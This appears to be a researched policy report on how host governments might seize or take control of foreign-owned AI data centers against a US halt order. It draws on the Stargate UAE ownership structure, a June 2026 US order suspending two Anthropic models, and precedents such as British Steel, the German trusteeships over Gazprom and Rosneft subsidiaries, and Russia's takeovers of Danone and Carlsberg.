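# Seizure of foreign-owned data centers by host governments in a crisis

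## A US halt order and a data center on foreign soil

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses computers and the power and cooling equipment they need. AI companies use data centers to train models and to run finished models for customers. Training one model can occupy thousands of specialized chips for weeks. American companies operate many data centers outside the United States, and each is subject to two governments. The host state, where the data center stands, makes and enforces the law there. The home state, where the owning or operating company has its headquarters, can give that company orders wherever it does business. When the two disagree, the host state can take the drastic step of seizure, which means taking control of a foreign-owned facility without the owner's consent, whether or not title changes hands.

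Suppose an American company is training a model at a data center in a Persian Gulf state. Officials in Washington conclude that the model has become dangerous, or that the site is not secure, and send the company a halt order, a legally binding instruction to stop a training run or, in other cases, a continuing deployment of AI agents. The host government objects. It may have paid for the buildings, its ministries may depend on models running there, and it may suspect that Washington's real motive is commercial. The company's engineers can stop the training from California through the control plane, the software that starts, stops and authorizes work on the machines, but the host's police can reach the site within an hour.

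If the host government wants the run to continue, it must either persuade the company to defy Washington or take the site. It may have several legal ways to take it, from a short, paid requisition to outright nationalization, but taking the building may not give it control of the computing inside. Past takeovers in other industries are a limited guide. In 2023 Russia put the local subsidiaries of Danone, the French dairy company, and Carlsberg, the Danish brewer, under managers of its own choosing. A yogurt plant can keep running with local staff and local milk, but a data center that is controlled by software in another country may stop working.

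### Territory and nationality

A state needs a recognized ground for claiming authority over a person or an event, and two grounds matter for data centers abroad. The territorial principle covers conduct that takes place on a state's soil or has substantial effects there. The nationality principle covers a state's own nationals, including corporations, even when they act in another country. Both apply to the campus in the Gulf, because the chips are on the host's territory and the operator, the company that runs them day to day, is American. Neither ground automatically outranks the other, so the company can face two lawful commands and be unable to obey both. Companies often work abroad through a local subsidiary, however, and a subsidiary incorporated in the host state is a national of that state. The US government would then have to address its order to the American parent and rely on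 the parent to pass it down.

The two governments differ most in how they can enforce a command. International law lets a state make rules for its companies abroad, but not send police or inspectors into another country without that country's consent. The home state therefore has to act through the company's executives, bank accounts and licenses at home, while the host state can send officers to the site. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish claiming jurisdiction from having control, which they say depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

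Washington has claimed authority over data centers abroad on the basis of nationality before. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to give US investigators data in their control wherever the servers are, and negotiations with other governments followed. Richardson and colleagues expect claims over AI computing to need the same kind of diplomacy. The stakes would be higher, though, because a halt order would shut down computing that the host may be using, whereas a data request only requires a company to copy data.

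### How much computing comes under both

Richardson and colleagues also tried to measure how often the two claims overlap. In 2024 they asked an AI search tool the same question about each of 193 countries and checked the results by hand. They found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, all outside the United States, worth about $360 billion. They recorded the nationality of each project's operator, counting any company that ran the site or provided cloud services from it. Few projects have public figures for computing power, so the researchers used investment value as a stand-in.

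| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of value, AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company (in China or abroad) | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Other domestic company | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies operate fewer than a fifth of the projects, but those projects account for nearly half of the total value. The researchers combine this with an outside estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is on US soil, and they calculate that the US government could potentially reach about 76% of the global total.

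The true American share of this sample could be anywhere from 48% to 84%, because more than a third of the value has no known operator. Among projects with a known operator, it is about 75%. Chinese projects are hard to find in public sources, which would make the American share of the world total look larger than it is. The data also stop in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest Gulf deals. The study's definition of an operator can include a cloud company that rents space in someone else's building, so the study shows where Washington has a company to give orders to, but not who controls the building, which is important in a seizure.

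### Who owns what on a Gulf campus

Different companies can control different parts of a large AI site: the land and building, the power supply, the chips, day-to-day operation, and the model, which nobody can use without its weights (the numbers it has learned). One company can hold nearly all of these parts, but several companies share them at the biggest American-backed project in the Gulf.

Stargate UAE is the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi that the American and Emirati presidents unveiled in May 2025. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building the campus, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). It is also paying for the construction of the Stargate buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national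 security adviser and the Emirati president's brother, controls G42, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In a standoff with Washington, the Emirati president's security adviser would therefore also control the company that built the site.

The campus is to run on nuclear, solar and gas power, which has to cross Emirati territory to reach it, whoever owns the plants. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images and company disclosures, names G42 as the likely owner of the chips in *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, but adds that reported export agreements would let G42, Oracle or both acquire 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The partners' joint announcement, SoftBank's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), names two American companies as operators: OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT,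 and the software company Oracle. OpenAI is also the intended user of the chips, so the models on them will presumably be its own.

Little of this has been tested in practice yet. On November 18, 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that the site had no working capacity, and it expected the first 200 megawatts in December. That forecast relies on a satellite image from November 2025, so it could easily be off by some months. Epoch AI projects that the site will reach one gigawatt by early 2028, with the computing power of about two million Nvidia H100 chips.

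According to Arab News' *Oil to algorithms*, Microsoft paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake in the Emirati group G42 in 2024 and joined its board, and G42 owns most of Khazna Data Centers, which has led the UAE's expansion in very large sites. Microsoft therefore has a share in the group that owns the buildings but does not control it.

If Abu Dhabi wanted to override a halt order under this arrangement, it would hardly need to expropriate the building, which belongs to a company under its own national security adviser. It would need to displace the operators, for instance by having G42 keep Oracle's staff out and put in its own. The Americans would lose a contract and access to machines, but perhaps no real estate. The nationality principle does not give the US jurisdiction over G42, which is not an American company, though American export rules still apply to the chips it buys. Seizing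 a site where the American operator also owns the building and the chips would be a simpler legal case but a bigger step for the host.

### The order of June 12, 2026

The US government has already shown that it can make an AI company shut down models worldwide in an evening. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two most powerful systems, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company disabled both models for all customers. The law professor Rozenshtein writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that Anthropic could not reliably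 sort its users by nationality. The government was concerned about a method of getting around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said publicly that it thought the problem was minor, but it complied.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it now needs a license for certain transactions, with no public rulemaking beforehand. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. DW reported that Commerce lifted the controls at the end of June, after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Bove (2026) reported in Fortune on July 1 that global access to Fable had returned.

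The order applied to two named models, and Anthropic's other models stayed up. It did not require Anthropic to close a data center, stop a training run or turn off a chip. It also did not bar American citizens, who lost access only because Anthropic had no quick way to separate them from everyone else. No host government obstructed the order, and Anthropic could carry it out on systems it controlled. As a precedent for a halt order, the June 2026 case is good evidence of how quickly the home state can act and of a company's willingness to obey an order it disputes. It offers no evidence of what a company would do if a second government demanded the opposite.

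In one respect, the controls reached further abroad than the headlines suggested. The letter lifting them, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, freed the models from licensing for "export, reexport, or in-country transfer". An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country. On that wording, if a copy of the weights had been on servers in a host state and the host had installed its own manager there, Anthropic would have needed an American license to hand the weights over.

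It is unclear whether the order was lawful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a person who sends a prompt and reads the reply never receives the model's weights or source code, and that Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend those controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the existing power was insufficient. In mid-June, the law firm Morgan Lewis still listed that extension among proposals pending in Congress (*Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny*, 2026).

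Washington could use export law more easily against a model on a foreign campus than against one in the United States. Copying weights to Abu Dhabi sends the model across a border, and Rozenshtein considers weights the cleanest fit for export law. A model trained abroad from the start is harder to reach because its weights are created outside the United States. Washington would then have to rely on the chips and servers, many of which US export rules already cover, or on the operator's nationality. The export rules also restrict some end uses and end users, and Morgan Lewis warns that companies may face competing legal duties from other countries.

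Since June the government has also applied pressure less formally. An executive order of June 2 disclaimed any licensing requirement for new models. But according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 on June 26 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released the model broadly only after the administration agreed. The think tank is a firm critic of the administration, though its account of the limited launch relies on OpenAI's own announcement. The government had still not published its framework for such models in October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed as unknown whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments.

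Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the June order was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally, whether it was a sound response to a security problem or a disproportionate one. He is probably right about the motive, but a government that depends on American models has to plan for what Washington can do as well as what it intends. In June, foreign users lost two models overnight because of a dispute between an American company and the US government.

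### Data centers in a war

After the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf neighbors that host American forces. In March these attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times. In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in a video that included a map of its supposed location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which houses US troops.

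An outside enemy carried out these attacks, so they are little evidence of whether a host government would seize a site from its operator, though they show the conditions in which the question might arise. Emirati officials have since begun to revise their plans for the project, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Four of them said the single campus will probably become a network of sites across the country. The changes under discussion include missile interceptors and underground halls.

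The UAE's stake in the machines is also growing. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the finished Stargate cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. Officials are considering facilities inside mountains for the most sensitive data, including the military's. A halt order during another war could cut off computing that the UAE's ministries, and perhaps its armed forces, were using.

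## Kinds of takeover, from requisition to nationalization

A host government that wants to keep an AI run going against an American halt order can take control of the data center in several ways, which differ in who owns the site afterwards, who gives the staff their orders, and whether the owner can expect to be paid.

An order to perform requires a company to carry on its own business, such as running a furnace or serving its existing customers. The company keeps its property and its managers. A requisition goes further by making the company hand property over to the state or work for it, usually for a limited time and for pay. For example, an army requisitions a ferry when it takes the boat for a month and pays the owner for its use.

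In a temporary administration, the state or a court appoints a manager, sometimes called a trustee or fiduciary, who exercises the owner's powers over the company. The owner keeps the shares but cannot vote them. Russia did this with Danone and Carlsberg. In a forced sale, the owner must find a buyer acceptable to the government by a deadline. In November 2022, the British government ordered Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, to sell at least 86% of a factory in Newport, Wales. Vishay, an American company, completed the purchase in March 2024.

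Nationalization is the direct expropriation of a whole company or industry, with title passing to the state. Expropriation can also mean taking a single building, or leaving the owner with title but removing its value. Police or soldiers may occupy a site without a legal order, and the government often formalizes the seizure afterward. In June 2010, Venezuelan state oil workers and the National Guard blockaded the yards of Helmerich & Payne, an American drilling company, and President Chávez decreed the expropriation later that month.

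| Form | Who holds title | Who directs the staff | How long it lasts | Payment to the owner | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to perform | Owner | Owner's managers, within the order | Until the state withdraws it | Sometimes, for losses | Hours, if a law exists |
| Requisition | Usually the owner | The state, or the owner's managers working for it | Usually days to months | Usually due | Hours to days |
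| Temporary administration | Owner | A manager whom the state or a court appoints | Months on paper, sometimes years | Often only afterwards, on application | Same day |
| Forced sale | Owner, then the buyer | Owner, then the buyer | Permanent | The sale price, often a poor one | Months to years |
| Nationalization | The state | The state | Permanent, unless the state resells | Due under most laws, but the sum is often disputed | Weeks to months |
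| Occupation without legal form | Owner | Whoever holds the site | Until the occupiers leave or a legal order follows | None, unless a court or tribunal awards it | Hours |

One company can go through several of these forms in turn. At British Steel and at a German subsidiary of Gazprom, the Russian gas company, the government first took control and later took ownership.

### British Steel, April 2025

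Jingye, a Chinese steel group, bought British Steel in 2020, when the company was in serious financial trouble, according to La Tribune's *British Steel* (2026). Its plant at Scunthorpe, in northern England, had the last two blast furnaces in Britain still making iron from ore. In spring 2025 Jingye said the business was losing about £700,000 a day and planned to close the furnaces. The government believed the company had stopped ordering enough coking coal and iron ore to keep them burning. A blast furnace that cools can be impossible to restart, so ministers had days, or at most a few weeks, to act.

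On Saturday, April 12, ministers recalled Parliament from its Easter break, and both houses passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act the same day. The act let ministers direct how a steel company in England used particular equipment if the company had stopped using it, or was at risk of stopping, and ministers thought continued use was in the public interest. If the company refused, officials could enter the site, by force if necessary, and run the equipment themselves. Disobeying was a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Within days the government was paying for coal and ore.

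Jingye kept all its shares, and on paper the act mostly let the government give the company orders. In practice, the government now decided what the plant bought and whether the furnaces stayed lit. This was a seizure because the government took control without the owner's consent, even though title had not changed hands.

In March 2026 the minister Chris McDonald told Parliament that Jingye could use a compensation scheme only when the intervention ended. An independent assessor would then decide what amount, "if any", was appropriate, according to Parallel Parliament's *Jingye Group* (2026).

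The intervention ended in nationalization. The Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026 let ministers take a steel company's shares or its property into public ownership, according to MoneyAM's *British Steel could be nationalised within days; royal assent granted* (2026). The act received royal assent on July 15, and the government had nationalized British Steel by the next day, Associated Press' *U.K. nationalizes Chinese-owned British Steel to protect nation’s steelmaking capacity* (2026) reported. The regulations in UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026 Work packageable things* are titled "British Steel Limited Property Transfer", so ministers apparently took the company's property and left Jingye with the shares. The clauses that the Commons considered in June included one to repeal the 2025 act and one to require the government to look for a private buyer, according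 to Valerie Vaz MP's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*.

Jingye may receive nothing for British Steel. On July 16 a minister told the Commons that the government had sought a commercial deal but did not think it would get value for the taxpayer, according to Westminster Brief's *British Steel*. In the autumn the government would appoint an independent valuer to judge whether any compensation was due, and the amount "could be nil". British Steel had been making losses for some time, which lowers its value, and the cost of cleaning up the site could lower it further. In the June debate, the Liberal Democrat MP Sarah Olney tried to hold back any payment until the government had published an estimate of those environmental liabilities (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Jingye called the nationalization "outright robbery" and threatened to go to court, according to Industrial Info's *U.K. Nationalizes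 British Steel, Angers China*. On August 25 it again demanded full compensation under international law (Arnoldi, 2026, *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment*).

The Scunthorpe takeover is the closest in purpose to the data center scenario of those in this section. A democratic government took over a foreign-owned plant because the owner was about to switch it off, and did so within a day of deciding to. But the cases differ in some ways. Jingye wanted to close the furnaces to stop losing money, and Beijing had not ordered it to. The workers at Scunthorpe knew how to run the plant, wanted to keep their jobs, and needed only coal and ore, which the government could buy, whereas a data center's staff may depend on a control plane in another country. A stopped training run can also usually restart from its last checkpoint, a saved copy, as long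 as somebody still has it. A host government would therefore find it harder to argue that it had to act immediately, unless it feared that the operator would delete the checkpoint or unless hospitals or ministries were using the model at the time.

### Germany's trusteeships over Gazprom and Rosneft

Germany took control of Russian-owned energy companies in 2022 without taking their shares, at least at first. Gazprom Germania, the holding company for Gazprom's German business, operated critical gas infrastructure. In spring 2022 its shares moved to another company in unclear circumstances, and nobody had reported the transfer to the government as the law required. The economy ministry responded on April 4 by making the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, the company's fiduciary, according to the regulator's *Fiduciary management of SEFE Securing Energy for Europe GmbH*.

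The short order, which the law firm Raue quotes in *GAZPROM Germania under state control and now?*, gave the regulator the shareholders' voting rights and the right to dismiss, appoint and instruct the managers. The managers also needed the regulator's approval to dispose of the company's assets. Four days later, the regulator decided that the company would appoint Egbert Laege, a former energy executive, as an administrator with full power of attorney to work alongside the existing management (Bundesnetzagentur, 2022).

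The ministry based the trusteeship on the Foreign Trade and Payments Act, and at least one legal commentator objected that the act provided for trusteeships by general regulation, not by an order against a single company. In June the ministry moved the trusteeship to the Energy Security Act, which Parliament had just amended. On November 14, seven months after the first order, it ordered changes to the company's capital that made the federal government its only owner. Nobody challenged that order before the deadline.

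Rosneft, the Russian state-controlled oil producer, had stakes in three German refineries, which gave it about 12% of the country's refining capacity. The takeover of its German companies began in March 2022, when the managers of its main German subsidiary asked the ministry for help. They wrote that business partners, including their own bank, were refusing to work with them even where sanctions allowed it, and that the company could become insolvent. Germany's Federal Administrative Court (BVerwG) describes these events in its judgment, *Anordnung der Treuhandverwaltung über inländische Tochterunternehmen des Rosneft-Konzerns* (2023). The ministry ordered a trusteeship over the companies on September 14 and published the order two days later.

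The ministry gave Rosneft no hearing beforehand. It had heard in August that the Russian parent wanted up to half a year's payment in advance for oil, about €1.8 billion, which would have drained the subsidiary's cash. The court held that the ministry could lawfully act without a hearing because even a very short notice period could have let the parent strip the company, as Gazprom had seemed about to do when it tried to liquidate Gazprom Germania. An operator that can shut down a data center remotely could do damage much faster than Rosneft could have moved its money, so a host government would have a similar excuse for giving no warning.

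The two subsidiaries had sued the ministry together with their Russian owners but withdrew their claims in February 2023. By then the regulator could give their managers orders. The court dismissed the owners' claims in March.

A trusteeship under the Energy Security Act can last at most six months at a time, and the ministry extended this one six times. The Bundestag, the German parliament, then created a new legal basis for it with the *Gesetz zur Anpassung von Straftatbeständen und Sanktionen bei Verstößen gegen restriktive Maßnahmen*, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt in February 2026. The law allows a trusteeship with no end date as long as EU sanctions bar business with the company. The ministry must review it every six months, and the trustee may not transfer the shares. A lawsuit does not suspend the order. The company pays the trustee's costs. An owner who wants compensation must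 apply within a month after the trusteeship ends and must be able to claim the German constitutional right to property, which is doubtful for a company that the Russian state controls.

The ministry ordered the open-ended trusteeship on February 27. Rosneft sued again, but the case is on hold, according to a German government reply to a parliamentary question, reported in October in *Rosneft-Klage gegen PCK-Treuhandverwaltung ausgesetzt* (2026). According to *The indefinite derogation of Rosneft’s German assets from US sanctions* (2026), by the Polish research institute OSW, Berlin would still prefer that Rosneft sell voluntarily, which would avoid Russian retaliation and a claim for compensation, but it is also considering nationalization.

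American sanctions still affected Rosneft's German subsidiaries after Berlin took control of them. When the United States sanctioned Rosneft in October 2025, it exempted the subsidiaries only until the end of April 2026. OSW reports that some contractors refused to sign agreements beyond that date, and the refinery at Schwedt risked insolvency. The United States made the exemption indefinite on March 5, a week after the new trusteeship began. Washington agreed with the German takeover, but a government that seized a data center to defy Washington would be unlikely to get an exemption, and it would need American chips, software and spare parts.

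### Emergency laws that could reach a data center

Democracies sometimes seize companies without a clear legal basis, and courts can reverse the seizures. In April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take possession of most American steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The mills' executives stayed as managers for the government. In June the Supreme Court ended the seizure because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorized it. It therefore matters whether a host country has a law that covers data centers, though less so where parliament can quickly pass a new one.

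Germany's best-tested takeover power, trusteeship under the Energy Security Act, does not cover data centers, although German law lists information technology among its critical sectors. The act allows a trusteeship where there is a "concrete danger" that a company will fail to do its part in the energy supply and that security of supply will suffer. A paper by the Bundestag's research service confirms that this applies only to companies that run critical energy facilities (Bundestag, 2026). The act also allows the expropriation of energy companies at market value if a trusteeship would not be enough.

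The trusteeship law of 2026 applies only to companies under EU sanctions against Russia. The general clause of the Foreign Trade and Payments Act, which the ministry used first against Gazprom Germania, is broader, covering threats to "public order and security" in any sector. However, the ministry was able to act in 2022 because of an unreported share transfer, and a remote shutdown command from California is a different kind of event. The Federal Requisitions Act covers threats to the existence of the state and the needs of defense, and a dispute over an AI run would rarely qualify.

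France has wider powers. Its defense code, which Parliament revised in 2023, allows the government to requisition people, goods and services when there is a present or foreseeable threat to "activities essential to the life of the Nation". On their face, these powers could cover the operator's engineers as well as its servers.

Britain has treated data centers as critical national infrastructure since 2024, but that status gives the government no power to take them over, and the 2025 act covered only steel. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is the general fallback. It applies mainly when an event or situation "threatens serious damage to human welfare", for example by disrupting supplies of money or energy or a communications system. It also covers threats of serious damage to the environment, and war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Emergency regulations under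 the act can provide for the "requisition or confiscation of property (with or without compensation)", but they lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. Ministers did not use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic. The powers might apply to an AI model that banks depend on for payments, but it is hard to see how they would apply to a company training its next product.

India's Telecommunications Act 2023 lets the government take temporary possession of a telecom network on the occurrence of "any public emergency, including disaster management, or in the interest of public safety". Another section, on national security and war, lets it take over a network's control and management. Both powers apply to a data center only if it counts as part of a telecom network. A cloud data center might qualify through its links to customers, but the case is weaker for one filled with AI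 training chips. The power of temporary possession also covers only companies that hold a telecom authorization.

The law of the United Arab Emirates is the least clear. Article 21 of the constitution allows the state to take private property only for the "public benefit", by law and for just compensation. It does not authorize a ministry to appoint a manager, and there is no well-known Emirati counterpart to the German trusteeship. This may matter little at Stargate UAE, where the government could act through G42 without any emergency powers.

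Governments can also fill gaps in the law quickly. Britain passed its steel law in a day. The German parliament took about a month to pass the 2026 trusteeship law, according to OSW.

### Three borderline cases

A host government that wants to stop a computing run can cut the data center's power. The site then relies on its generators until the diesel runs out and the machines shut down. This is not a seizure, because the host controls only the power supply. The owner still controls access to the machines, and nobody else can use the chips. If the outage lasts long enough to make the investment worthless, it may still count as an indirect expropriation under an investment treaty. A host that wants the run to continue can use a power cut only as a threat.

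A host might instead forbid local staff to obey their headquarters. Whether that amounts to a seizure depends on the scope of the ban. If it covers a single instruction, such as the halt order, the company's managers still run everything else, and the measure is close to an order to perform. If it covers all instructions from abroad, only the state can direct the staff, so the ban is in effect a temporary administration and therefore a seizure. The German orders required managers to get approval before disposing of assets, and also gave the regulator the votes and the power to instruct. Had the ministry imposed only the approval requirement, Gazprom would have kept control of its subsidiary.

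The hardest case to classify is a lockout by a state-owned landlord. Any landlord may shut out a tenant who has stopped paying rent, and state ownership alone does not make the landlord's decision an act of the state. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a company's conduct is attributed to the state if the state directed or controlled it. A lockout on a minister's instructions, a few hours after a halt order, would therefore be the government's act, whatever the lease allowed. Whether it is also a seizure depends on who owns the equipment inside. If the American tenant owns the servers, the host has taken control of foreign property. But if the landlord owns the chips as well as the building, as G42 probably will at Stargate UAE, the site was never foreign-owned and the host has seized nothing. The American operators' legal claim would then rest on their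 contract.

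## Russia's temporary administration of Danone, Carlsberg and others

Russia responded to Germany's trusteeships by creating its own takeover power. On April 20, 2023, the Bundestag passed a law that let the German government sell Rosneft's German assets. Five days later, President Putin signed Decree 302, which let the Russian state run the property of owners from "unfriendly" countries. Its first targets were the Russian power companies of Uniper, a German utility, and Fortum, a Finnish one. OSW's *The state takes control of Western companies in Russia* (2023) describes the move against Uniper as a direct response to the German takeovers. Russia later used the same method on the Russian businesses of Danone and Carlsberg and on an American-owned canning company. These cases are good evidence of what happens to a business after a state removes its owner from control.

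### How the decree works

The President of Russia's decree *On the Interim Administration of Certain Assets* lets the state take temporary control of assets when unfriendly countries take Russian property, restrict Russian owners' rights or threaten to do either. It also lets the state act when there is a threat to Russia's national, economic or energy security. A security threat is enough, so the government need not show that any Russian asset has been lost. The unfriendly countries include the United States, Britain, Japan and every member of the European Union. The decree covers land, buildings, movable goods, shares and other property rights, which is broad enough to include a data center and its servers.

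The president places a company under temporary administration by adding it to an annex, and the change takes effect on publication. An administrator then exercises all the owner's powers "except for the powers to dispose of the property". The administrator is normally Rosimushchestvo, the federal agency that manages state property, but the president can choose another institution. The administrator must inventory the property and keep it safe, and it pays its costs out of the property's income. Only the president can end the arrangement.

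This leaves the foreign shareholder with little more than legal title. Rosimushchestvo can vote the shares and run the company through a board it appoints. The owner cannot give instructions or count on dividends, and it will struggle to find a buyer for shares it does not control. The agency nevertheless insisted that owners "are not stripped of their assets" and had only lost the right to make management decisions, according to TASS's *External management of Unipro, Fortum has no relation to ownership*. Whether such temporary control counts as expropriation is a question for investment tribunals.

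The German ministry had to renew its trusteeship over Rosneft's companies every six months, and a court reviewed it. The Russian decree has no time limit and does not provide for a hearing or compensation. A bill of April 2022 would have gone further by letting an outside administrator sell a company's assets as well as run it, but parliament never adopted it, according to Denuo's *Decree of the President of the Russian Federation on temporary management* (2023).

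Rosimushchestvo said it wanted to keep the power companies running without interruption and to protect them from the "influence of political positions of certain unfriendly countries". A host government that overrode an American halt order could give almost the same explanation.

### New directors within days

Decree 302 covered the German company Uniper's 83.73% stake in its subsidiary Unipro and Fortum's 98% stake in its Russian subsidiary. The two subsidiaries had about 7% of Russia's generating capacity. On April 26, a day after the decree, two managers from Rosneft, which had lost control of its own subsidiaries in Germany, became the new directors of Unipro and Fortum's Russian subsidiary.

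On July 16, 2023, Putin signed Decree 520, which added all of Danone Russia and Baltika, Carlsberg's Russian brewer, to the annex. Danone had 76% of the Russian market for drinkable yogurt in 2021, and Baltika was the country's second-largest brewer, according to *Nationalization of Russian Assets of Investors from Unfriendly States Continues* (Solomakhina, Klepalov and colleagues, 2023).

Both owners were already trying to leave Russia. Carlsberg had signed an agreement on June 23 to sell Baltika and was waiting for regulators to approve it. On the day of the decree, Carlsberg said in *Presidential Decree Places Baltika Breweries Under Temporary Russian State Administration* (2023) that it had received no official information from the Russian authorities. On July 17 Rosimushchestvo appointed Taimuraz Bolloyev, a Putin ally who had run Baltika from 1991 to 2004, as the company's president.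 A day later Danone Russia had a new board and a new general director, Yakub Zakriev, Chechnya's 32-year-old agriculture minister and a nephew of the Chechen leader, Ramzan Kadyrov, according to Fortune's *Russia escalates war on seized western assets, transferring local Danone, Carlsberg units* (2023).

On July 19 Carlsberg announced that it "no longer retains control of the management or operations of Baltika Breweries" (The Moscow Times, *Carlsberg says implications of Moscow taking over Baltika Breweries unclear*, 2023). Danone made a similar statement a week later but stressed that it was still the legal owner, according to Just Food (2023).

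In each case the decisive step was to replace the company's registered director, who can sign contracts, move money and dismiss staff. The state could do that from an office in Moscow, without occupying twelve dairies and eight breweries. Some 8,000 people at Danone Russia kept the same employer under new management.

Solomakhina and colleagues, lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb, expected the next targets to be companies that had announced plans to leave Russia, especially where the foreign shareholders' instructions were "disruptive to the Russian economy". An instruction from headquarters to shut down a data center would fit that description.

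### How the cases ended

| Russian company | Foreign owner | State took control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unipro | Uniper, Germany | April 2023 | Apparently still under state management |
| Fortum's subsidiary, now Forward Energo | Fortum, Finland | April 2023 | Arbitration claim against Russia |
| Danone Russia, now Logika Moloka | Danone, France | July 2023 | Sold at a discount, May 2024 |
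| Baltika | Carlsberg, Denmark | July 2023 | Sold at a discount, December 2024 |
| Ariston's subsidiary | Ariston, Italy | April 2024 | Returned to the owner, March 2025 |
| Glavprodukt | Leonid Smirnov, United States | October 2024 | Court transferred it to the state, July 2025 |

Danone kept its public statements mild and negotiated. In March 2024 Putin released its Russian business from temporary administration, and Danone then sold the business to Vamin R, a firm from Tatarstan whose owner had joined the board after the seizure. The state needed Danone to make the sale because the decree did not allow the administrator to sell. The price was 17.7 billion rubles (about $190 million), 56% below an independent appraisal, and 7.7 billion of that was to go toward the business's debts, according to Interfax's *Danone obtains clearance to sell Russian assets* (2024).

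Danone put its total loss at €1.2 billion, but before the seizure it had already expected to lose up to €1 billion by selling. Since December 2022, Russia had made all departing companies sell at half price and pay an exit fee. The seizure may therefore have cost Danone much less than €1.2 billion. It had a larger effect on who got the business. According to The New Times' *«Systems»: Danone's Billion-Dollar Business Was Given to Kadyrov's Circle for Free* (2025), the investigative outlet Systema found that the buyers borrowed the money for the shares and repaid that loan with one from a subsidiary of the company they were buying, which would mean that Danone's former business funded its own sale.

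Carlsberg fought back in October 2023 by ending the licenses under which Baltika brewed Tuborg, Holsten, Kronenbourg and other Carlsberg brands. It gave Baltika until April 2024 to use up its stocks. Carlsberg's chief executive said that Russia had stolen the business. A Russian court promptly barred the patent office from registering the end of the licenses, and in December it ruled the termination invalid, according to Interfax's *Denmark's Carlsberg receives around $320 mln in deal to sell Baltika* (2025).

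In November 2023 Russian police arrested Baltika executives Denis Sherstennikov, whom Bolloyev had replaced, and Anton Rogachevsky. Investigators accused them of helping companies linked to Carlsberg obtain 40-year rights to Russian brands. Carlsberg called the allegations fake, and a St. Petersburg court dismissed the case in 2024, according to Vinetur's *Carlsberg Surrenders Control of Baltika Brewing* (2026). The brand dispute also spread to Kazakhstan, where Carlsberg's business contested a court ruling that barred it from marketing Baltika beer, Inside Getränke (2024) reported.

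Putin released Baltika on December 2, 2024, and within weeks Carlsberg sold it to a company that Carlsberg said was owned by two longstanding Baltika employees. Carlsberg received about 2.3 billion Danish crowns ($320 million) and full ownership of its businesses in Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan, and both sides dropped their lawsuits. The cash came to about 30% of the 7.52 billion crowns at which Carlsberg had valued its net assets in Russia at the end of 2022, according to RTÉ's *Russia approves $320m sale of Carlsberg assets to local businessmen*. The Anti-Corruption Foundation, a Russian opposition group, claims that the real buyer was the billionaire Gennady Timchenko, a close ally of Putin, and that Baltika was worth 150 to 200 billion rubles, more than four times the price. The Ukrainian outlet United24 Media reported these claims in *Carlsberg Sells Baltika Brewery to Russian Billionaire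 Linked to Putin*. Both organizations strongly oppose the Kremlin.

The owners of the power companies have not reached a deal. Uniper found a Russian buyer for Unipro, but Putin did not approve the sale, according to LeaveRussia, a project that tracks foreign companies in Russia. Uniper's best-known legal victory against Russia concerns the natural gas that Gazprom stopped delivering in 2022, not Unipro. Fortum wrote off €1.7 billion and notified Russia of a dispute under investment treaties in July 2023. When Russia would not negotiate, Fortum began arbitration in early 2024 and estimated its claim at "several billions of euros", according to The Moscow Times' *Finland's Fortum Seeks Compensation for Seized Russian Assets* (2024). Moscow denies that it expropriated anything. In 2025 the UN's register of investment disputes still listed the case as pending (UNCTAD's *Fortum v. Russia (I)*).

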